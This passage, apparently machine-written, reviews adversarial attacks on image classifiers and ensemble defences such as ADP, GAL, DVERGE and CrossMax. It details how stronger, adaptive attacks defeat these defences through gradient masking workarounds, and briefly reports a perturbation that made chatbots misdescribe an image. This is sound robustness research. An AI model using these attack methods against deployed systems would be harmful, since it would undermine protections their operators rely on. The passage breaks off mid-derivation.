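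With the small classifiers, the researchers also measured how much each attack raised the probability of the target class at every depth. The momentum attack on the output had its largest effect in the last layers of the source network, but not necessarily in the last layers of the target networks. The best middle-layer attacks raised the probability throughout both the source and target networks. The rise reached about 80 percentage points in some layers of the target networks when the source was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, but only about 40 when it was VGG-19. Far fewer images were classified as the target class with VGG-19 as the source.

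An image can therefore take on another class's features in the middle layers, and attacks that achieve this transfer much better. This seems to conflict with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that attacks on middle layers do not fool late ones. However, the feature distribution attack had twice the budget, and its classifiers could detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe can. Its best layer in ResNet-50 was also the twelfth of sixteen blocks, which is later than "middle" suggests. The results for attacks on the earliest layers were more consistent with the probe experiments, because the resemblance to the target class faded in deeper layers. These attacks still caused many errors, but the model seldom predicted the target class.

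An attack can transfer without making the image resemble any particular class. In untargeted tests with ε = 8/255, the best attacks that both moved the image away from its original class and changed its features caused errors on 79% of images on average, 27 percentage points more than the best ordinary attack. With DenseNet-121 as the source, an attack that only pushed the features away from their starting point, without using class information, did slightly better still.

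### Same mistakes and different mistakes

When an attacked image fools two models, they may choose the same wrong label or different ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) calls agreement on the wrong label the same mistake effect. The study measured it as

P(both give the same label | both are wrong)

One study made untargeted examples on VGG-16 and compared pairs of models on the images that both misclassified. It concluded that models tend to make the same mistake on such images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had reported.

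Such agreement does not prove that the perturbation adds features of the wrong class. If two networks both rank "malamute" second for a photograph of a husky, an attack that only weakens the evidence for "husky" will make both predict "malamute". This explanation is plausible because Ganeshan and colleagues found that untargeted PGD usually promotes a class that already ranked fairly high. The same-mistake effect also counts against the assumption that different networks often rank different wrong classes second, which underlies the curvature argument of Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

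A random target class gives a stricter test, since it is rarely the runner-up in either network. In the comparison above, only 3% of the errors that targeted PGD caused on ResNet-50 were predictions of the target class. Attacking a middle layer raised the share to 38%. These results are consistent with the 2016 finding, because the untargeted attacks could produce any wrong class, including one that both models ranked as likely.

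The distinction affects any defence that takes a vote. If an attack fools three of five models into giving the same wrong label, that label wins by three votes to two. If each of the three gives a different wrong label, the correct label wins with two votes. An attack may therefore transfer to most of the models and still fail to change the result of the vote.

### Comparing FGSM and PGD layer by layer

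None of these studies tracks which class FGSM and PGD examples resemble at each layer when the two perturbations have the same length. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compares the two attacks by layer in a ResNet-18, but it counts active features without identifying the class they support. In the early and middle layers, both attacks mostly activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images did. In the last of the four groups of layers, the ratio was 1.02 for FGSM and 2.8 for PGD.

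We would expect this if repeated steps adapt the image to the last layers of the attacked network. If both attacks used the same ε, a longer perturbation could not explain the difference, because FGSM's is already close to the maximum length. The larger number of active features could mean that PGD examples contain strong features of another class, or equally that they contain an abnormal mixture, as in the plots by Siddiqui and Breuel.

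*FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence about the middle layers. They trained extra classifiers on a network's middle layers and used them, together with networks that reconstruct the input, to correct the network's answers. Under FGSM at several budgets, combining a middle-layer classifier with the output gave higher accuracy than the output alone. They also offered a proof that middle layers keep useful features of the original class, but it establishes only that a middle-layer classifier can be right when the output is wrong, not how often this happens.

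The complete system was tested against both attacks at ε = 2/255, with 20 steps for PGD. The attacker knew the original network but not the corrections.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 9.7% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 5.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 0% | 19.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the corrections recovered 39 percentage points under FGSM but only 11 under PGD. On CIFAR-100, they recovered about 19 points under both. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that PGD left less usable information about the original class, and longer perturbations cannot explain the difference. But the system also reconstructs the image and chooses its corrections partly at random, so these figures do not reflect the middle layers alone.

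PGD probably affects the last layers of the attacked network more than FGSM does, given the counts of active features and how much further the original label falls. The evidence does not establish that PGD produces more of another class's features in the middle layers. To test this, researchers could attach probes to a source and a target network, scale both perturbations to the same length, and compare only the images that are still misclassified under both attacks. If PGD raised the probes' scores for the wrong class mainly in the source network's last layers, while FGSM had a similar effect in both networks, that would help explain why single-step attacks sometimes transfer better.

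## Ensembles trained so that their members fail differently

A vote among several networks corrects an attack only if most of them still classify the image correctly, which rarely happens when they have learned the same task from the same images. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) averaged the predicted probabilities of three, five and eight copies of ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. Attacks transferred from similar ensembles at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy to 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.7% respectively. At ε = 0.03, all three ensembles misclassified every image.

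Suppose an attack fools one member of a three-member voting ensemble and transfers to each of the others independently with probability t. The chance that it fools at least one more member, and so may swing the vote, is 1 − (1 − t)², which is 88% when t is 0.65 and 10% when t is 0.05. Since 2019, researchers have tried to lower t by training the members together. However, an attacker who can see the whole ensemble does not depend on transfer between members, because the attack can follow the gradient of their average.

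### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members to disagree about the wrong classes. Networks that share a second choice tend to make the same mistake under attack. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), gives the members different second choices while all of them still rank the correct class first. Training minimises the sum of the members' classification losses minus this reward:

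α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM)

F is the average of the members' probabilities, and H is its entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes. The matrix M has one column for each member, containing its probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. For two members, the determinant of MᵀM is 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of their columns. It is 0 if both members spread probability over the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they give probability to entirely different wrong classes.

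For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, three members might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. One could give 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, another to plane, truck and cat, and the last to bird, deer and horse. The determinant would then reach its maximum of 1. The entropy term keeps these small probabilities from falling to zero. Pang and colleagues proved that without it, the best solution gives the correct class all the probability, which leaves none among the other classes to diversify.

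They tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with white-box attacks. Under FGSM at ε = 0.02, accuracy was 61.7% with ADP and 36.5% for an ordinary ensemble. Under ten-step PGD with the same budget, the figures were 30.4% and 6.6%. They also reported less transfer between members at ε = 0.05. But the reward applies to the members' predictions on training images and does not stop a single perturbation from weakening the correct class in every member. When Yang and colleagues trained their own ADP ensemble and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, 60% to 70% of attacks transferred between members.

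### What more steps did to ADP

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen published defences, including ADP. They attacked the released CIFAR-10 ensemble at ε = 0.01, where Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy under PGD with ten steps of ε/10. The table shows how accuracy changed as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack.

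| Attack on ADP, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications towards the original image. It can therefore succeed where an attack that starts near the original gets stuck.

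At the original step size of ε/10, ten PGD steps can move a pixel value by at most ε. But PGD starts from a random point, and a value that starts at −ε may need to move 2ε to reach the most damaging limit. About half of the values start on the wrong side of the original and can't reach that limit, even if the gradient never changes sign. Tripling the step size puts the limit within reach, which probably explains much of the first drop.

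Tramèr and colleagues had suspected from the published numbers that the attacks had not converged. BIM tended to do better than PGD, although PGD's random start usually helps an attack. ADP also seemed more robust than adversarial training at ε = 0.02, though the original results showed this under BIM (31.0% for ADP against 27.8% for adversarial training) but not under PGD (30.4% against 32.8%).

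Accuracy fell from 48% to 10% when only the number and size of the steps changed. A robustness figure from a short attack therefore means little unless the testers also show that more steps no longer lower it. Single-step figures can be even more misleading. FGSM left ADP with 61.7% accuracy, while the strongest attack reduced it to zero with half the budget.

Attacks in the same study defeated two other ensembles. One, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. A hundred steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

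### Gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to separate the directions in which the members are vulnerable. If two members' loss gradients point the same way, a step that raises one loss also raises the other. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises this for every pair of members a and b:

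GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇ₓJₐ, ∇ₓJ_b))

The most similar pairs contribute most to the sum. Training minimises the members' average classification loss plus 0.5 times GAL. Ordinary ReLUs hinder this training by producing many zeros in the gradients, so the members use leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs.

Even gradients at right angles give limited protection against an attacker who can see all the members. Suppose N members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. A step along the sum of the gradients raises each member's loss by 1/√N as much as a step along that member's own gradient, or 58% as much for three members. Some direction will raise every loss unless the gradients cancel. With equal lengths and equal angles, cancelling requires a cosine of −1/(N − 1) between each pair, or −0.25 for five members.

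Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transferred attacks, which they computed on a separate ensemble of five networks with the same design as the target. FGSM took one step, and I-FGSM and the momentum attack took ten steps of size ε/10. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03. Conv-4 is a small convolutional network, and the mixed ensemble combines networks of four designs.

| Members | Training | FGSM | I-FGSM | Momentum |
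|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | Ordinary | 14.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Conv-4 | GAL | 45.3% | 51.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 28.8% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-20 | GAL | 58.4% | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Mixed | Ordinary | 27.9% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Mixed | GAL | 55.8% | 61.8% | 42.4% |

I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM against the ordinary ensembles but worse against the diverse ones. This fits the idea that repeated steps help when source and target have similar curvature and hurt when they do not. If both kinds of target received the same attacked images, as the design implies, the reversal must come from the targets. They could still differ in how sensitive they are to a perturbation's length, which favours FGSM.

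At ε = 0.09, however, FGSM kept its lead only against the diverse ResNet-20 ensemble. The momentum attack outperformed FGSM against every diverse ensemble at both budgets. GAL training also used noisy copies of the images, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the noise.

GAL on its own was less effective than ensemble adversarial training, which trains on perturbations from fixed outside networks. For ResNet-20 at ε = 0.03, accuracy under the strongest transferred attack was 50.0% with GAL, 65.9% with ensemble adversarial training and 71.3% with both.

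### Why the losses must also be smooth

Gradients at right angles describe the losses at one point only. A short distance away, they may already point in similar directions, and two decision boundaries can lie close together even though the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. *TRS* (2021) therefore adds a requirement that each member's loss be smooth. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If an attack moves the image by δ, the loss J_G of another member G then satisfies

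J_G(x + δ) ≤ J_G(x) + ∇J_G(x)·δ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

If δ points along the attacked member's gradient and G's gradient is perpendicular to δ, the middle term is zero. A perturbation of length 0.5 can then raise G's loss by at most 0.125 if β is 1, but by as much as 5 if β is 40. Smoothness also limits how far an iterative attack can turn away from its first direction.

The theorems in *TRS* bound the probability that an attack fools two models that both classified the original image correctly. The lower bound rises with the similarity of the models' gradients, so transfer is hard to avoid when the gradients agree. Smoothness and low gradient similarity together guarantee low transfer. The bounds apply to pairs of models and do not certify the ensemble's answer for any particular image.

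*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) describes TRS training as adding two penalties to the classification loss. One grows with the cosine similarity between members' gradients, and the other with the gradients' size. Gradients that are small throughout a region cannot differ much from one another, but a penalty during training does not ensure that they stay small everywhere. The *LOTOS* paper (2024), which presents a later ensemble method, calls the TRS procedure a heuristic. The TRS paper compared the method with six earlier ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks, and reported higher robustness than all six and less transfer between members.

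### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE works with the features behind a member's mistakes instead of its gradients. It first finds an image that looks like one class to a person but has another class's features inside one member. Yang and colleagues call this step feature distillation. For member i and layer l, it solves

minimise over z: ‖fᵢˡ(z) − fᵢˡ(x)‖²  subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

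The function fᵢˡ computes the layer's features, x is the image whose features the procedure copies, and xₛ is an unrelated image that the procedure may change only slightly. The other members then learn to give the altered image the label of xₛ.

With two members, A and B, a training round has four steps:

1. The procedure draws a photograph of a dog as xₛ and one of a car as x. It uses a layer that it chose at random for the current pass through the training data.
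2. It changes the dog, in ten steps with momentum, until A's features at that layer resemble those of the car. The result still looks like a dog, but A tends to classify it as a car.
3. It does the same with B, starting again from the original dog.
4. It updates A on the image made with B, and B on the image made with A. Both updates use the label "dog".

If A gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 on the image made with B, its loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. A can do this by relying on different features from B. A does not train on the image that exploits its own weakness, so it can keep features that are fragile but useful for ordinary photographs. With more members, each one trains on the images made with all the others.

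For ensembles of three, Yang and colleagues allowed distillation to change each pixel value by up to 0.07. They attacked each member with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03, with a step size of ε/5 and five random starts. Only 3% to 6% of successful attacks also fooled another member. When the ensemble was trained with GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

Transfer rates did not always stay low in larger ensembles. When five members were trained with the same limit of 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth. Yang and colleagues did not explain this and used a limit of 0.05 for ensembles of five and eight.

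Low transfer between members does not alone make an ensemble robust. Distilling only from deep layers reduced transfer between members more than distilling only from shallow ones, but made the ensemble less robust. With distillation from the last group of layers, the ensemble kept 32.8% accuracy under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, compared with 50.7% for the first group. The members distilled from shallow layers were individually harder to attack, which seems to have mattered more than low transfer.

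### Four kinds of training under the same attacks

Yang and colleagues also compared DVERGE with ADP, GAL and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each transferred attack took 100 steps of size ε/5. An image counted as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 attacked versions, one for each combination of three surrogate ensembles, five attack runs and two loss functions. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts. The comparison did not include a single-step attack. The table shows accuracy for ensembles of three models.

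| Training | Clean images | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |

DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between its three members at ε = 0.03, but a white-box attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. The white-box attack targets all the members together, so it doesn't depend on transfer from one to another. Adversarial training did much better against white-box attacks, but its accuracy on clean images was about 14 points lower than DVERGE's.

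With eight members, DVERGE's accuracy rose to 65.0% under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03 and to 56.5% under white-box attacks at ε = 0.01. GAL's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 21.7% under transferred attacks but rose from 9.3% to 38.8% under white-box attacks at ε = 0.01.

The surrogates in the table's transfer test were ordinary ensembles. An attacker who knows the defence can train a surrogate with the same method as the defence. Against that attacker, accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for DVERGE and from 39.8% to 13.8% for GAL, while ADP's accuracy stayed close to zero, at 1.4%. Much of DVERGE's and GAL's protection against transfer therefore depended on the attacker using an ordinary surrogate.

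This evaluation is more convincing than ADP's original one because the white-box attack targeted the complete ensemble and was checked for convergence. Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 50 to as many as 1,000, which lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. They did not try a substantially different method, such as Brendel and Bethge's attack, which had removed the last few points of ADP's accuracy.

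### Guarantees and standard tests since 2023

Deng and Mu designed interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) as an addition to existing ensemble methods. It creates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and distributes them among the members by a probabilistic rule, so that different members learn to handle different hard cases. A further penalty strengthens the weakest members. iGAT improved the performance of four existing defences by up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks.

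They also proved that an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors on average than a single network, under assumptions including that the networks already handle the relevant images reasonably well. The theorem concerns pairs of unaltered images that are close together but belong to different classes. It helps explain why combining adversarially trained networks helps, but it does not guarantee a correct answer under attack.

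CEAR does provide such a guarantee. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train five networks on images with different amounts of random noise and add noise again when classifying. To certify an answer, they classify many noisy copies of the image and calculate a lower limit p on the probability of the most common label. If p exceeds one half, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

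R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence and covers every attack within that distance, both single-step and iterative.

With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, CEAR's certified accuracy at R = 1 is 20%, compared with 11% for a single network and 16% for SWEEN, an earlier ensemble of networks trained with noise. A perturbation with ε = 0.03 can have an L2 norm of up to 1.66 on these images. CEAR's certified accuracy is 15% at R = 1.5 and 10% at R = 1.75, so it lies between those values at 1.66. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. CEAR gives up a lot of accuracy for this guarantee, since its certified accuracy is only 47% even at R = 0.

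Sadig and colleagues also measured transfer by attacking one member at a time with three attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test suite, and testing the results on the ensemble. At ε = 0.03 the attacks succeeded on 46.0% of CIFAR-10 images against CEAR and 60.1% against SWEEN. They succeeded on 48.3% against a version of CEAR with equal noise for every member and a different voting rule, so varying the noise may have contributed little. An adaptive attacker would target all the members together and average the gradient over many samples of the noise.

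*E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has neither a robustness certificate nor a test against adaptive attacks. It trains three student networks to imitate one teacher and averages their class scores. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The correct class gets the lowest temperature, and each student gets a different random assignment of higher temperatures to the other classes. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 among images the model classified correctly before the attack. BIM and PGD each took ten steps of 0.01.

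| Defence | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 90.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Average single student | 36.4% | 41.8% | 87.8% |
| E-SMAD | 34.9% | 40.5% | 88.7% |
| ADP | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GAL | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |

The ensemble does barely better than its average student, and slightly worse under PGD. Most of the apparent robustness must therefore come from how each student is trained, not from differences between students. Temperature has a large effect. When the temperatures were 2 to 11 instead of 20 to 29, FGSM succeeded against the ensemble on 87.8% of images.

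The gap between BIM and PGD points to gradient masking, because the two attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps and differed only in PGD's random start. Training at high temperatures can produce very large class scores. Once the temperature is removed, the probabilities may be so close to 0 and 1 that the computed gradient vanishes, and an attack that uses its sign cannot change the image. A random start could move the image to a point where the gradient is usable. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple remedy that defeated an earlier distillation defence: dividing the class scores by a large constant before computing the gradient. Naseem and colleagues did not report this test, and their PGD used ten steps of ε/10, a schedule that had proved too short for ADP.

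## Combining the layers of one network: a defence and its re-evaluation

A defender can also build an ensemble from the layers of a single network, because an attack on the output usually leaves the original class recognisable in the middle layers. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their layer-probe results to build such a defence. They reported robust accuracy close to that of the best adversarially trained networks, without using adversarial training. Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, traced much of this accuracy to gradient masking. Their corrected attack reduces the defence's accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

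### Four noisy copies in one input

The defence first turns each 32 × 32 image into four versions. One keeps the full resolution, and the others are shrunk to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels and then enlarged again, which blurs them. Each version has three colour channels, so the network receives twelve channels in total. Each version also gets its own random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary human eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina.

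The coarse copies make fine-grained perturbations less effective. If shrinking averages the pixels, each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy is the mean of 64 original ones. Moving each of those 64 up or down by 8 at random typically changes their mean by only 8/√64 = 1. To change the mean by the full 8, the attacker has to shift all 64 in the same direction. The budget allows this, so the defence does not rule out an attack on the coarse copies, but the perturbation must contain broad patches as well as fine noise.

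The random noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, while the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.03.

For their main experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They gave it a new output layer and a new first layer that accepts twelve channels, then trained the whole network on CIFAR images at a low learning rate. Higher rates could give equally good accuracy on clean images but much lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined.

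### How CrossMax combines the layers

The next step freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on each layer. CrossMax then combines the classifiers' scores in a way that limits the influence of any one layer. If the scores were simply averaged, an attacker could concentrate on one layer and give a wrong class a high enough score there to dominate the average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who devised CrossMax, compare it to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a single extreme bid doesn't set the price.

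If z(l, c) is the score that layer l gives to class c, CrossMax computes

a(l, c) = z(l, c) − max over classes k of z(l, k)

b(l, c) = a(l, c) − max over layers m of a(m, c)

score(c) = median over l of b(l, c)

The first subtraction sets the highest score in each layer to zero, and the second sets the highest remaining score for each class to zero. The table applies the rule to a photograph of a dog that an attack has caused the third layer to misclassify. Scores are listed in the order dog, car, cat.

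| Layer | Original scores | After subtracting the layer's maximum | After subtracting each class's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
| Second | 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, −1.5, −2 | 0, −1.5, 0 |
| Third, fooled | 0, 9, 1 | −9, 0, −8 | −9, 0, −6 |
| Combined | Mean: 1.8, 3.7, 0.5 | | Median: 0, −1.5, −1 |

The mean of the original scores picks "car" because of the single score of 9. CrossMax picks "dog" and would still do so if that 9 were 900.

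The median suits ensemble members of equal quality, such as separately trained networks. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, so when combining layers, the researchers replaced the median with the second- or third-highest value for each class.

The order of the subtractions strongly affects robust accuracy. With ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4/255, measured robust accuracy was 22% for the full rule and 0% with the two subtractions reversed. The median alone gave 4%, as did using only the first subtraction, while using only the second gave 0%.

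### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, the attack suite used for ranking models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. They used AutoAttack's slower version for models with random components, which runs two forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 for ResNet-152 models without adversarial training.

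| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions, final output only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| Four resolutions, CrossMax over the layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| CrossMax over three such self-ensembles | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

The headline figures of 72% for CIFAR-10 and 48% for CIFAR-100 come from combining three complete self-ensembles, so they are not results for the layers of a single network. Brief adversarial training with FGSM raised them to 78.1% and 51.3%. The best results on the leaderboard at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from adversarially trained networks.

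The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, which gives the 71.9% a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It is also somewhat unclear what the headline figures measure, because a randomised model can misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next. The paper describes adversarial accuracy as the accuracy on the attacked images when they are fed back to the network. It also lists lower accuracies after each of the two attacks. After the second attack, the three combined self-ensembles had 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. These lower figures probably count an image as an error once it has fooled the model during the search, even if the model later classifies it correctly under new noise.

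To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the second-highest value in CrossMax with a mean in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 self-ensemble, then attacked the new model. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they argued that the drop would have been much larger if the original model had masked gradients. But both versions kept the random noise and the two subtractions, so if these obstructed the attack's search, they would have protected both versions. A more informative test would run images computed on a simpler version through the original defence.

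The 57.8% is suspicious because the same comparison lists clean accuracies of 59.9% and 57.2% for variants of the model, which suggests that the attack did hardly any damage.

### Do recognisable perturbations indicate robustness?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also cited the appearance of the attacks as evidence of robustness. Their interpretability-robustness hypothesis is that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that make sense to people. Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. When the researchers attacked their own network for 400 steps, a pear gained an edge that divided it into two apples, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure drew recognisable pictures of the target classes. An ordinary ResNet-152 also classified one of these pictures as a girl, the target class, and a leading adversarially trained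 network labelled it "woman". When pictures were generated from either of those two networks, only the network used to generate them classified them as the target class.

This is evidence that the network responds to shapes that people also use. However, the attacks on photographs could change each pixel by up to 128/255, which is 16 times the budget in the robustness tests. Attacks with that much freedom may produce a recognisable mountain even if meaningless changes within 8/255 can still fool the network.

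The defence's structure may also produce smooth perturbations regardless of whether the network is robust. Each copy is approximately a linear function of the image, Aᵣx, plus noise. If gᵣ is the loss gradient for copy r, the gradient for the original image is

∇ₓJ = Σᵣ Aᵣᵀgᵣ

For the 4 × 4 copy, the transposed matrix Aᵣᵀ spreads each value over a patch of roughly 8 × 8 pixels. Every gradient is therefore a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and an attack that follows it for many steps can build up large shapes.

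Later work by Fort supports this explanation, although it had a different purpose. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated images from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text. They wrote each image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all of them together to match a description. This produced coherent scenes of volcanoes and of Cambridge at night, while adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Fort and Whitaker point out that small perturbations easily fool CLIP. The same fragile model can therefore produce noise or a recognisable picture, depending on how the attacker represents the image.

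Representing a perturbation at several resolutions may also help it transfer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used open versions of CLIP to perturb a photograph of a turtle towards the text "a cannon". At ε = 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. At 20/255, none of the four described a cannon. The test used only one photograph and did not include an ordinary perturbation for comparison, so the multi-resolution form may not be the reason for the transfer.

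A broader comparison suggests that recognisable images and robustness are loosely correlated. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks. For each class, they started from random noise and changed it until the network gave that class a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes whose images varied in especially few directions produced recognisable animals. In another, with 43%, no class did, so a network can have substantial robust accuracy without producing recognisable images. The correlation across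 networks is too weak a basis for inferring a particular defence's robustness from its images.

### What stronger attacks left

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues retrained the defence and attacked it with the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives their corrected results.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
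| Full adaptive attack | about 11% | about 14% |

The models have the same weights in every row, so the falling accuracy reflects only the attacker's search. Plain PGD with 500 steps did better than AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger test. This may be because AutoAttack's versions of PGD shorten their steps when the loss stops improving. Random noise makes the loss fluctuate, which could trigger this shortening even while the attack is making progress.

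Most of the reduction in accuracy came from adapting the attack to the defence. On CIFAR-10, changing from AutoAttack to 500-step PGD lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the adaptive attack lowered it by another 43. On CIFAR-100, the reductions were 13 and 21 points. By contrast, more and larger steps alone had cut the ADP ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 10%. A convergence test that only adds steps would have revealed ADP's weakness but not this defence's.

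The adaptive attack separately addressed the two sources of masking, the random noise and the CrossMax rule. It averaged gradients over many draws of the noise and computed them on a version of the model that combines the layers with a mean instead of CrossMax. It then used the finished images against the unmodified defence. This resembles a transfer attack whose source model shares all the target's weights.

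### Averaging out the noise

The noise changes on each run, so two gradients computed at the same image can differ greatly. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the random changes, much as Wu and colleagues did to make perturbations transfer between networks. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation when it is used against a randomised defence.

Suppose that, for every pixel value, the average gradient is one-tenth as large as the noise in a single measurement. If the noise is normally distributed, a single gradient has the correct sign 54% of the time. FGSM then moves 54% of the values in the right direction and 46% in the wrong one, so if the loss is roughly linear, it does only 8% of the damage that the correct signs would. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the noise tenfold, so the sign is correct 84% of the time and the damage rises to 68%.

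Repeated small steps do some of this averaging, because the network draws new noise at each one. If each step has a 54% chance of moving a pixel value in the right direction, 500 steps move it a net 40 steps that way on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 steps. If we ignore the limit set by ε, about 96% of the values end up on the correct side. This may partly explain why 500-step PGD did comparatively well. An iterative attack can therefore beat a single step on a randomised defence because it samples the noise more often, even if it gains nothing from following the curvature of the loss.

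*SAFER*, a later defence from *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), relies on randomly altered views of each image. It gave large gains against attacks computed on a surrogate, but had only a small advantage over the unprotected model when the attacker averaged the gradient over eight new views at every step.

However, noise is unlikely to fully explain the multi-resolution defence's accuracy under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a version of AutoAttack that already averages gradients over repeated draws, and accuracy remained high. CrossMax causes a different problem for the attack, which averaging cannot solve.

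### Why a mean gives more useful gradients

CrossMax uses only a few of the available scores at a time, and some of them count in the wrong direction. In the dog example, the final score for "dog" is 0 because the first two layers both rank that class first. It stays at exactly 0 when their scores change slightly, so its gradient is zero. The other two final scores are

score(car) = z(2, car) − z(2, dog)

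score(cat) = [z(1, cat) − z(1, dog)] − [z(2, cat) − z(2, dog)]

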